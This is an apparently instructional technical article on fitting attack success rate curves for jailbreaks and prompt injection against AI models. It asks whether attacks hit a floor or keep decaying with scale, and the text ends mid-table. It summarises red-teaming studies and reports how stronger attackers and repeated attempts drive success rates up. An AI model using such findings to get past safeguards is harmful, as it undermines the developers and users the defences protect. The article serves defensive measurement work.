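# Telling an asymptotic floor from slow decay in fitted attack success curves

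## What is a floor on an attack success curve, and why does it matter?

An attack on an AI model is an input designed to make the model do something its developer trained it not to do. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page, email or file, which an AI agent reads during a task and then obeys. Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which an attack of stated strength succeeds. A judge, which may be a person, another model or a simple rule, decides whether an attack succeeded.

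An attack success curve plots this rate against scale, meaning whatever the defender has increased: the model's size, or the computation spent on training or defending it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). That range is a factor of about 1,500, or a little over three decades (factors of ten). Most of their tests were classification tasks, where they counted a success only if the model classified the example correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes were not counted.

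Attack success does not always fall as models get larger. Howe and colleagues found that the median success rate on film reviews was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and below 20% against the largest, but on spam detection the rate rose over one more-than-fiftyfold increase in model size. Adversarial training, which means training the model further on attacked examples, had a steadier effect, and enough rounds of it brought the success rate below 5% for models of every size.

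If an attack success curve falls as scale increases, it may be approaching zero, or it may be approaching a floor, a positive value that the success rate stays above however large the scale becomes.

### Two formulas and three kinds of axis

The simplest formula for a falling curve is the pure power law, p = A·N^(−α). Here p is the attack success rate, N is the scale, A is the rate at N = 1, and α is the exponent, which sets the speed of the decay. With an exponent of 0.5, every tenfold increase in scale divides the rate by about 3.2. The rate never reaches zero, but it drops below any positive target at a large enough scale.

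Adding a constant to a power law gives the offset power law, p = E + A·N^(−α). The offset E is the floor, so with E = 0.02 the rate approaches 2% as N grows. The same formula is common in work on language models' training losses. In that setting, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the offset can shrink the estimated exponent by more than half.

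On ordinary axes, both formulas give a steep drop followed by a long tail that is hard to read. On a log-log plot, equal factors span equal distances along each axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A pure power law is a straight line on this plot, with slope −0.5 if the exponent is 0.5. An offset power law starts nearly straight and bends towards the horizontal as it nears its floor.

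Howe and colleagues draw many of their curves on another vertical scale, the logit, which for a success rate p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and a rate of 2% has a logit of −3.9. The logit stretches both ends of the range, so a fall from 2% to 1% moves it by 0.70, while a fall from 50% to 49% moves it by 0.04.

### A running example

Suppose an attack's true success rate is p = 0.02 + 0.4·x^(−0.5), where x is model size relative to the smallest model tested. The floor is 2%. An analyst who does not know this formula measures the rate without error at x = 1, 10 and 100, then fits a straight line on log-log axes by least squares. The line has a decay exponent of about 0.42.

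| Relative size x | True curve (floor of 2%) | Fitted straight line (no floor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 40.9% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 0.12% |

Within the measured range, the line misses by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points. These misses are smaller than the standard error from sampling alone, which is 2.2 points at a rate of 42% with 500 test prompts per model. Outside that range, the line's predictions quickly become much too low. At 10,000 times the smallest size, the true rate is nearly three times the predicted rate, and at a million times the smallest size, it is seventeen times the predicted rate.

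### A floor belongs to an attack, a budget and a test set

A floor of 2% depends on the attack setup as well as the model, so it doesn't mean that 2% of the model's behaviour is beyond repair. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a measured success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability is defined only once someone has specified the set of harmful requests, what counts as success, and what resources and information the attacker has. Changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated, and the same must be true of the floor, since it is the limit of the success curve.

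An older example of a fitted floor comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked them with barely visible changes to the pixels. Their best model classified 74% of the attacked images correctly. Their fitted curves levelled off near 90% accuracy even with unlimited compute, which puts the floor on attack success at about 10%. In a small study of people viewing attacked images, they estimated that human accuracy also levels off at around 90%, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Much of the floor therefore came from the combination of this attack and this test set, and an attack restricted to images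 that keep their label would have a lower floor, or possibly none.

For current language models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much attack success rates can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied an automated attacker for 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With Anthropic's dedicated injection filters switched off, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. A newer, stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same scenarios. The models' ranking also reversed, with the success rate against Claude Opus 5 rising from 2.68% under the older attacker to 90.93% under the newer one. (The Fable figures describe a composite system, because other safety classifiers diverted most of its coding requests to an older model, and every successful attack went through that older model.) A floor fitted to the older attacker's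 results would have been little help in predicting the newer attacker's success rate. Anthropic cautions that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The choice of test set has a similar effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic's later card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Other test conditions may also have changed, so the added scenarios and attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 2.8-point difference is larger than the floor in the running example.

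### More scale and more attempts

The attack budget is the compute or number of attempts the attacker may use on each target. It has its own limit, which people easily confuse with the floor.

Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392). The number 392 comes from an earlier study of the model Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The study used the best of 392 sampled responses per prompt for the first attack but only a single response for the second, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

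The effect of repeated attempts on a floor depends on how successes are spread across prompts, which a curve of single-attempt rates doesn't show. For example, a very large model might reach a floor of 2% for single attempts. If every attempt on every prompt has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 tries per prompt raise the success rate to 87%. If one prompt in fifty always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate stays at 2%.

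Real systems seem to lie in between. Citing Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that in a graphical interface without safeguards, one injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 98% after twenty attempts. Evidently some scenarios were much harder than others, and in about a fifth of them all 200 attempts failed. In a constrained coding environment, the same model had a success rate of zero after 200 attempts, which again shows that the rate depends on the setting.

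An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that the spread of success rates across prompts can change while the average stays about the same. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 prompts from two Llama 2 models, varying how randomly the models picked their words. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more prompts went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

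So each attack budget has its own floor. With a budget of ten attempts, for example, the floor is the limit that the success rate approaches as the model grows. If the model is held fixed while the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches a different limit, which may well be close to 100%. Even if a model family's single-attempt success rate falls to zero as the models grow, an attacker who makes enough attempts could still succeed against every size built so far.

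Published attack success rates are often measured with different budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares jailbreaks under the same number of calls to the target model, points out that many evaluations standardise the prompts and the judge but keep each attack's original search settings. If a curve combines results from several sources and the larger models happened to face more attempts, it would flatten at the right-hand end even without a floor.

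### What depends on the answer

A floor limits how far scale alone can reduce an attack's success rate. Suppose the developer in the running example wants single attempts to succeed less than 1% of the time. The fitted line predicts that a model about 6,500 times the size of the smallest would achieve this, but under the true curve no size would. Growing the model a hundredfold from x = 10,000 would lower the rate only from 2.4% to 2.04%. The developer would have to change the defence, and would want to know that before paying for the scale. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) derives scaling laws for image classifiers to estimate the cost of a desired level of robustness. If that level lies beyond the floor, scaling cannot reach it at any cost, but a pure power law would still give a finite estimate.

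Rates this low matter because, as the Italian research institute AI4I (2026) points out, even a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful outputs at millions of interactions a day. At a million attacks a day, the two predictions for x = 1,000,000 come to about 20,400 successes and about 1,200. A measured rate of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. The Decoder reports Opus 5's record of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios alongside OpenAI's earlier admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because if the true rate were 2% and the scenarios were independent draws, a test of that size would still show no successes about 7% of the time.

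A floor would also change the forecast of when defence overtakes attack. Howe and colleagues worked out how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size they studied, the attacker had the advantage, because it could less than double its compute each time the defender doubled theirs. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and they suggest that defence could win in the long run if the trend continues. That would require the compute needed for a 2% success rate to keep rising. If an attack with some fixed amount of compute has a floor above 2%, the attacker never needs more than that amount, and defence will not overtake attack at that success rate at any scale.

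## Which formulas have been fitted to attack success, and what does each assume about the limit?

Researchers usually choose a formula because it fits their measurements, but it also determines what the fitted curve does beyond them. A pure power law falls to zero for any positive decay exponent, so fitting one can never reveal a floor, whatever the data look like. Many published fits plot success against the attacker's effort, measured in compute or number of attempts, with the defended model held fixed. These curves rise, so their limit is a ceiling on the success a persistent attacker can achieve.

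### Straight lines on the logit scale

Besides the Pythia models, Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used six classification tasks, plus one in which a chat model should refuse harmful questions. They trained each classifier on 20,000 examples and evaluated the adversarially trained ones on 500. For the undefended classifiers, they plotted medians over at least three seeds (training runs that start from different random numbers). They also set the attack strength separately for each task so that success rates would not all sit at 0% or 100%, which makes model sizes easier to compare within a task. Their main attack, an automated one called GCG, ran for ten iterations on film reviews and spam but only two on the harder tasks.

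When they raised the attack's compute and held the model fixed, success rose smoothly. They fitted straight lines to the logit of the success rate against the logarithm of attack compute, and an appendix works out what such a line implies. Write K for attack compute, a for the slope and b for the intercept:

log₁₀(p/(1−p)) = a·log₁₀K + b

Raising 10 to the power of each side gives the odds, p/(1−p) = 10^b·K^a. Solving for p gives

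p = 10^b·K^a / (1 + 10^b·K^a)

When K is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the success rate is p ≈ 10^b·K^a, a power law with exponent a. When K is large, the failure rate is 1 − p = 1/(1 + 10^b·K^a) ≈ 10^(−b)·K^(−a), a power law with exponent −a. With a = 1 and b = −2, for example, the success rate rises from 1.0% at K = 1 to 9.1% at K = 10, 50% at K = 100, 90.9% at K = 1,000 and 99.0% at K = 10,000.

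The formula assumes that attack success approaches 0% as the attacker's compute shrinks and 100% as it grows, so it cannot represent a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. Both tails share one exponent, so measurements in the middle of the range determine the fitted curve at both ends, where there may be few data or none.

The same algebra applies if the horizontal axis is the defender's scale N. A falling straight line on the logit scale then means odds of B·N^(−a) for some constant B. At large N the success rate is close to B·N^(−a), a pure power law with no floor, and at small N it still cannot exceed 100%. An analyst who wants to allow for a floor E has to add it, for instance by fitting p = E + (1−E)·B·N^(−a)/(1 + B·N^(−a)).

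Howe and colleagues warn that their fitted lines can be misleading. On one Qwen2.5 task, judging which of two conversations is more harmless, larger models appeared by eye to hold up better against stronger attacks, but the fitted slopes suggested the opposite.

### How the offence-defence forecast rules out a floor

To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every round of adversarial training and attacked the copies with increasing compute. For each copy, they interpolated the attack compute at which the success rate crosses 2%. They plotted this against the compute used for defence on log-log axes, with a separate line for each model size. With 500 test examples, a 2% success rate is at most ten successes and has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the position of each point is approximate.

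A straight line on this plot means K = C·D^s, where K is the attack compute needed for 2% success, D is the defence compute, s is the slope and C is a constant. Every slope was below 1, which is why the attacker has the advantage. But any positive slope means that K grows without limit as D increases, so an attack of fixed strength must eventually drop below 2% success.

The logit line makes the implication stronger. Odds of 2% are 0.0204, so if the logit line keeps the same slope a throughout the defence,

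p/(1−p) = 0.0204·(K / (C·D^s))^a

If attack compute is fixed and defence compute D grows, the odds of success fall in proportion to D^(−a·s), so the success rate approaches zero as a pure power law. With a = 1 and s = 0.5, each hundredfold increase in defence compute would divide the odds by ten. If an attack with enough compute had a floor above 2%, the offence-defence line would level off instead.

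The suggestion that defence could win in the long run, "if this trend continues", therefore depends on each line staying straight and on the lines for larger models continuing to move in the defender's favour. Both are extrapolations, and the second starts from the model with the least data. To keep compute similar across sizes, the researchers gave the smallest Pythia model 60 rounds of adversarial training with GCG and the largest only five, so the largest model's line has very few points.

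Some curves in the same study did flatten. The models had trained against attack text added at the end of a prompt. When the text was inserted 90% of the way through instead, larger models kept most of their robustness, while some smaller ones improved slowly or reached a plateau. When it was placed at the front, robustness did not transfer reliably at any model size. Curves for a different attack, also added at the end, showed no plateau in the range studied. The study describes these shapes but does not fit a formula that could have estimated a floor.

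*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same data to study a different quantity, the burden of defence. This is the total compute, including the search for attacked examples, needed to bring the success rate to 10% or less and keep it there at the next checkpoint. Accuracy on ordinary inputs must also stay within two points of its starting value. For film reviews, a power law fitted to this burden across seven model sizes has an exponent of 0.35. The narrower reported interval runs from 0.15 to 0.54 and the wider from −0.02 to 0.68. The paper classes this as a case where scaling helps, though the wider interval just includes zero.

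A power law for the amount of training needed to reach 10% attack success assumes that every model size can reach 10%. It rules out a floor above that level but not one at 2% or 5%, because the calculation stops at 10%. After adversarial training with a much weaker attack called RandomToken, no checkpoint of any size reached 10%, so there was no data to fit. The curves might have reached 10% with more training, or they might have been approaching a floor above it.

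### A sigmoid in the gap between attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, made the attacker's ability part of the horizontal axis. They used language models to imitate human red-teamers, people who look for weaknesses in a model by trying to make it misbehave, and the published version covers more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The capability gap g is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's, and the fitted line is

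ln(p/(1−p)) = 1.73·g − 0.79

On ordinary axes this is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%. When attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%.

To forecast how human attackers would fare, they fixed the human score at 0.898 and let the target improve. The formula then gives a success rate of about 30% against a target that scores 0.90, 11% at 0.95 and 0.7% at 0.99. Near a perfect score, the success rate falls by a factor of about 3.3 each time the target's remaining errors halve. The formula therefore predicts that people with fixed abilities will become steadily less effective against future models, with no floor above zero.

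That conclusion depends as much on the choice of a sigmoid as on the data. The curve can fit hundreds of pairs well along its steep part even when there are few successes in the far tail, where a floor would appear. Because the logit of a measured rate of zero is minus infinity, the researchers replaced such rates with 1/(2n), where n is the number of trials, so zero successes out of 100 would enter as 0.5%. Some Llama models were outliers, which suggests that the exam score doesn't capture everything that makes a target resistant.

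The exam can set its own limit. If faulty questions kept every model's score at or below 0.95, the fitted formula could never predict less than 11% attack success for the human attacker, however large the models became. Using the formula to forecast attack success from scale also requires a second curve that relates exam score to model size or compute, and that curve has its own limit.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) also uses a sigmoid. It predicts success from features of the attacker's input, such as the number of harmful examples and their share of all the examples given. The researchers estimated the parameters on some configurations and predicted the success rates of others, which is a better test than checking how closely the curve matches the points it was fitted to. But good predictions for new combinations of the same features cannot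 confirm the limits of 0% and 100%, because the logistic function has those limits whatever the data.

### A line that passes through zero

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, a little over two decades. They averaged the success rate over six groups of image changes, including altered colours and overlaid geometric patterns, and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of model size:

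success rate in % = −13.39·log₁₀(parameters) + 141.18

Each tenfold increase in model size lowers the fitted attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points, whether the rate starts at 50% or at 15%. The line therefore reaches zero near 35 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of the largest model tested. At 350 billion parameters it gives a rate of −13%, and below about 1,200 it gives more than 100%.

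The paper also fits a similar line to the number of training images. Its slope is −3.16 points per decade, so it would reach zero at about 4 × 10^17 images, 18 million times as many as in the largest dataset. Because the larger models tended to have more training data, the paper also fits both variables together. In this joint formula, attack success falls by 12.53 points per decade of model size and by only 0.46 per decade of data. With 22 billion training images, it reaches zero at about 40 billion parameters, close to where the line fitted to model size alone does.

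Zimmerli and colleagues describe the gains from data as saturating logarithmically. A logarithmic curve flattens on ordinary axes but has no limit, so a falling one must eventually cross zero. The line describes the measured models reasonably well, though the scatter around it is wide. Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, while the line predicts 30%. That gap is as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in model size.

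With so much scatter, other formulas would fit about as well. A pure power law that meets the line at the smallest and largest tested sizes has an exponent of 0.22. Halfway between those sizes on the logarithmic axis, the two curves differ by about four points, much less than Swinv2-L's distance from the line. At 35 billion parameters, the power law still gives a success rate of 8%. An offset power law could give a higher rate, and Zimmerli and colleagues cite the CIFAR10 study in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%.

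### Ceilings on the attacker's side

A ceiling becomes something to estimate in work by Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. They measured four types of jailbreak on a common scale of attack compute, across several model families and sizes, and fitted a saturating exponential to each rising curve. In its simplest form this is

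p = c·(1 − e^(−K/τ))

where c is the ceiling and τ is the compute scale that sets the speed of approach. Success reaches 95% of the ceiling at K = 3τ and 99% at K = 4.6τ, after which more compute achieves almost nothing. If c is below 100%, the formula says that some share of the targets will resist this attack forever.

The logit line instead assumes that success approaches 100% as attempts increase. VentureBeat reported success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. A logit line through these two points predicts 93% after 2,000 attempts and 98% after 20,000, while a saturating exponential through the same points levels off at 78.6%. Because both curves fit the two points, more data would be needed to tell which is right.

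To learn from these ceilings whether there is a floor, one would have to estimate c for many model sizes and see what value it approaches as models grow. If it approached 5%, even an attacker with unlimited compute would succeed only about 5% of the time against very large models. If it approached zero, there would be no floor against this attack at any budget. Wang and colleagues use the fitted curves to compare how efficient attacks are, and find that prompt-rewriting attacks tend to need the least compute. They also find large differences between goals, with misinformation typically easier to elicit than other harms. Averaging over these goals mixes fast and slow curves, so a single exponential may level off too early for the slow ones.

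Mixtures matter even more when the horizontal axis counts attempts. If each attempt on a given prompt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1−q)^k. If every prompt has q = 10%, the overall failure rate falls exponentially, to about 0.003% after 100 attempts. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across prompts, the average failure rate is 1/(k+1), which is close to a power law with exponent 1 and is still about 1% after 100 attempts. If attacks can never succeed on 5% of the prompts, the failure rate levels off at 5%, so attack success cannot exceed 95%.

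*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows slowly, as a polynomial, with the number of sampled responses, and exponentially once the attacker adds an adversarial injection. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the growth usually described as a power law in the number of attempts isn't one. It finds that the local exponent, the slope of the log-log curve at each point, rises from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of settling. A finite test set can produce this rise without any change in the model, because once the easier prompts have been broken, the curve depends on the few that remain, and the attack's failures on those decline exponentially. A floor on the defender's side would instead make the local exponent fall towards zero as scale grows.

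Forecasts of attack success at higher attempt counts are easier to check than forecasts for larger models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* predicts the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 samples, with a mean absolute error of 1.66, against 12.04 for a baseline method. Checking that prediction takes only another 900 attempts, whereas checking a forecast for a model ten times the size of the largest in a study requires training that model.

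### The formulas and their limits

In the table, K is attack compute, D is defence compute and N is model size.

| Formula | Limit built in | Fitted parameters | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit line in attack compute, p/(1−p) = 10^b·K^a | 0% with no compute, 100% with unlimited compute | a, b | Howe and colleagues |
| Offence-defence line, K = C·D^s | No floor above 2% for any fixed attack | C and s for each model size | Howe and colleagues |
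| Power law for the cost of reaching 10% success | No floor above 10%; a lower one remains possible | Exponent and constant | *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* |
| Sigmoid in the capability gap g | 0% as the target pulls ahead, 100% as the attacker does | Slope 1.73, intercept −0.79 | Panfilov and colleagues |
| Logarithmic line, p = u − v·log₁₀N | None; it passes through 0% near 35 billion parameters | u, v | Zimmerli and colleagues |
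| Saturating exponential, p = c·(1 − e^(−K/τ)) | A ceiling c, which may be below 100% | c, τ | Wang and colleagues |
| Scaling law for robust accuracy with a fitted limit | A floor on attack success, estimated near 10% | The limit and the rate of approach | Bartoldson and colleagues |

Only the image-classifier fit in the last row uses the data to estimate the floor that attack success approaches as the defence grows. The fits to language models either set that floor to zero or concern a different limit. They were made for other purposes, such as comparing attacks or measuring the balance between offence and defence, and omitting a floor parameter may do little harm there. However, nobody can cite these curves as evidence that the floor is zero.

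### Data with no steady fall

All of these formulas assume a trend, and some data have none. For undefended Pythia classifiers, Howe and colleagues' results on film reviews and spam differed in direction, and increasing model size did not help on a task that compares the lengths of two words. The results for Qwen2.5 were even less clear. Fitting a falling power law to such results would give an exponent, but its value would depend mostly on which task the analyst had picked.

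Attack success seems to change more regularly with model size after defence training. On the chat task, where the Qwen2.5 models had already gone through safety training, Howe and colleagues found that attack success fell at every step up in size. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found the same contrast in document-ranking search models, although it measured ranking loss under attack rather than attack success rate. A scaling law could not fit the robustness of models trained without attacks, but it fitted well after adversarial training, for both model size and data size. Larger models may mainly be better at learning from defence training, in which case there is little reason to expect a smooth decline from size alone.

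This could also explain why comparisons across companies look irregular. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) ran one automated multi-turn attack against ten models from eight developers, using the same 100 harmful requests for each. The models ranged from 12 billion to one trillion parameters. Success rates ranged from 42% to 100%, and size did not predict them. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against both the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3.

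The ten models come from eight developers and differ in much more than size, including how much effort went into their safety training. Six of the ten success rates were at or above 96%, so the attack was too strong to reveal differences among most of the models. It is also uncertain which parameters to count when measuring size. Nine of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. If size means the parameters used per word, the models range from 3.6 to 41 billion, which is about one order of magnitude instead of almost two. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the standard version of Kimi K2 and 42% of the time against the version that reasons before it answers, although both have a trillion parameters.

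## Why do a floor and a small exponent look alike over a short range?

When an attack success curve flattens, the rate may be falling quickly towards a floor or slowly towards zero. In the offset power law, p = E + A·N^(−α), the first case has a positive E, and the second has E = 0 and a small exponent α. Over a short range of model sizes, an analyst can lower E to zero, reduce α to compensate, and end up with almost the same curve.

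On a log-log plot, the downward slope of an offset power law is α·(1 − f), where f = E/p is the floor's share of the current success rate. In the running example, where E = 2% and α = 0.5, the floor makes up 5% of the rate at the smallest model, 14% at x = 10 and 33% at x = 100, so the slope falls from 0.48 to 0.43 to 0.33. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.43 would have the same slope at x = 10, so only the change in slope along the curve can distinguish the two.

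That change is small. The slope changes by α²·f·(1 − f) per unit of ln N, an expression that also appears in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026), a mathematical study of how AI models' errors fall as resources grow. The bend is sharpest where the floor makes up half of the rate, and even there it is only α²/4. An exponent of 0.1 therefore bends the curve 1/25 as much as an exponent of 0.5 does.

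### Reading the floor from the curvature

The same point follows on ordinary axes from expanding the formula in powers of ln N. Let M be the middle of the measured range on the logarithmic axis, and let u = ln(N/M), so that u = 0 in the middle. Write B = A·M^(−α) for the part of the rate at M that will eventually decay away. Then

p = E + B·e^(−αu) = (E + B) − αB·u + ½α²B·u² − …

Near the middle, the data give a level E + B, a slope αB and a curvature α²B. Suppose an analyst knows the level and slope exactly and guesses a floor E anywhere between zero and the level. Setting B = level − E and α = slope/B reproduces both numbers perfectly, whatever the guess. The curvature is then slope²/(level − E), which does depend on the guess, and solving for the floor gives

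E = level − slope²/curvature

In the running example at x = 10, the level is 14.65%, the slope is 6.32 points per unit of ln x and the curvature is 3.16. A pure power law with the same level and slope has a curvature of 2.73. Near this point, almost all the evidence for the floor is this difference in curvature. Later terms in the expansion also depend on the floor, but they matter even less over a short range.

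### Three sensitivities that nearly cancel

Another way to see the problem is to ask how much the curve moves when one parameter changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The three sensitivities are

- to E: 1
- to A: N^(−α)
- to α: −A·ln N·N^(−α)

Raising the floor E lifts the whole curve by the same amount. Raising A lifts it most at small sizes, but the lift hardly varies with size if α is small. At sizes of 1, 10 and 100, a unit increase in A raises the curve by 1, 0.32 and 0.10 when α = 0.5, and by 1, 0.79 and 0.63 when α = 0.1. The values for α = 0.1 are close to a constant plus a slight slope, which changes in E and α can together reproduce.

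To make the three effects cancel, raise E by a small amount δ, lower B by δ and raise α by δ·α/B. The net change in the curve is

δ·[1 − (1 + αu)·e^(−αu)] ≈ ½·δ·(αu)²

The constant and linear terms cancel, and the remaining difference shrinks with the square of the product of α and the log range. With α = 0.1 over two decades, raising the floor by one percentage point in this way moves the curve by at most 0.03 points. With α = 0.5, it moves the curve by about 1.5 points at the small end of the range and 0.3 at the large end.

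Statisticians call sensitivities collinear when one is nearly a weighted sum of the others. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, describe the same difficulty for training losses. Over a narrow logarithmic range, power-law terms with similar exponents become nearly collinear, and measurement noise causes severe extrapolation errors. The problem is much older than language models. As a function of ln N, an offset power law is a constant plus a decaying exponential, which is a sum of two exponentials, one with a decay rate of zero. *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, a physics paper, gives the example of radiation from a mixture of radioactive elements. The total radiation is easy to fit, but recovering the separate decay rates from it is a "famously ill posed problem".

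Researchers who fit training losses have the same problem estimating E, the loss that scaling cannot remove. According to *Skaling* (2026), E is hard to estimate because the other coefficients can change to compensate for it, so a wide range of parameter values fits almost equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares two well-known loss formulas by their condition number, which measures how much better the data determine the best-determined combination of parameters than the worst. The condition number is more than 100,000 times larger for the Chinchilla formula, which has an offset, than for the Kaplan formula, which has none. The formulas also differ in other ways, so the offset may not explain the whole gap.

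### A formula for three sizes

With three model sizes equally spaced on the logarithmic axis, an analyst can calculate the floor directly. Let each size be r times the one before, and let q = r^(−α), the factor by which the decaying part of the rate shrinks at each step. Then p2 − E = q·(p1 − E) and p3 − E = q²·(p1 − E), so

(p1 − E)·(p3 − E) = (p2 − E)²

When both sides are multiplied out, the E² terms cancel, which leaves

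E = (p1·p3 − p2²) / (p1 + p3 − 2·p2)

Numerical analysts know this as Aitken's delta-squared formula. The floor cancels when neighbouring rates are subtracted, so the ratio of successive differences, q = (p2 − p3)/(p1 − p2), determines the exponent. Zhao and Ren use this kind of differencing to get starting values for a full fit.

The running example has rates of 42%, 14.65% and 6% at x = 1, 10 and 100. The numerator is 0.00374 and the denominator is 0.187, so the formula gives the correct floor of 2%. If the middle measurement is 1.2 points too high, at 15.9%, then p2² equals p1·p3, and the numerator and estimated floor are both zero. With 500 test prompts, the standard error of the middle rate is 1.6 points, so an error of less than 0.8 standard errors is enough to reduce the estimated floor to zero.

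An equal error downwards, to 13.4%, raises the estimated floor to 3.4%. The two erroneous measurements differ by 2.5 percentage points at x = 10, but the resulting forecasts for x = 10,000 differ by a factor of about four. The curve without a floor gives 0.9% and the curve with the higher floor gives 3.6%, while the true rate is 2.4%. If the measured middle rate were a full standard error too high, the formula would give a floor of −0.7%, which is impossible for a success rate.

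For small measurement errors e1, e2 and e3 in the three rates, the error in the floor is approximately

(q²·e1 − 2q·e2 + e3) / (1 − q)²

If α·ln r is small, 1 − q is also small, and dividing by its square magnifies every error. The table gives the multipliers for sizes of 1, 10 and 100. A multiplier of −1.4, for example, means that measuring the rate 0.1 points too high lowers the estimated floor by 0.14 points.

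| Exponent α | Error at the smallest size | Error at the middle size | Error at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 | −0.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | −5.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 15 | −38 | 24 |

In the running example, with 500 prompts per model, sampling noise alone gives the estimated floor a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than the floor. If the exponent were 0.1, an error of 0.1 points in the middle rate would move the estimated floor by nearly four points.

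The multipliers depend only on the product of the exponent and the log range, so an exponent of 0.1 over ten decades gives the same multipliers as an exponent of 0.5 over two. It can be harder to estimate the floor from published curves than from the running example. An exponent of 0.22 roughly matches the line for Zimmerli and colleagues' image classifiers. With that exponent and only three models across the same size range, a one-point error in the middle rate would move the estimated floor by more than six points. Zimmerli and colleagues tested many more than three models, which averages out some of the noise.

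### Fixing the floor and refitting the rest

If the offset power law is correct, three perfect measurements determine the floor, so the difficulty so far comes from noise and limited range. In *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009) distinguish this problem from one in which even perfect measurements would not determine a parameter. They studied models of chemical reactions inside cells, but their definitions apply to any fitted formula.

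A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if changing it, together with some of the others, leaves every predicted measurement the same. For example, if the measurements depend only on the product of two parameters, doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction, so repeating the same measurements more precisely cannot help. A practically non-identifiable parameter has a single best value, but in at least one direction even extreme values fit well enough that the data cannot rule them out. More or better data will eventually resolve this.

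The profile likelihood is the standard tool for telling these cases apart. To compute it for a floor, an analyst fixes E at each of a range of values, refits A and α as well as possible each time, and plots the misfit against E. A common measure of misfit is to divide the gap between each data point and the curve by that point's standard error, square the results and add them up. With this measure, the values of E whose misfit is within 3.84 of the minimum form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

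The next table does this for the running example, with the true rates as the measurements and standard errors for 500 prompts per model.

| Floor held fixed at | Refitted exponent | Misfit | Predicted rate at x = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.75% |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0 | 2.4% |
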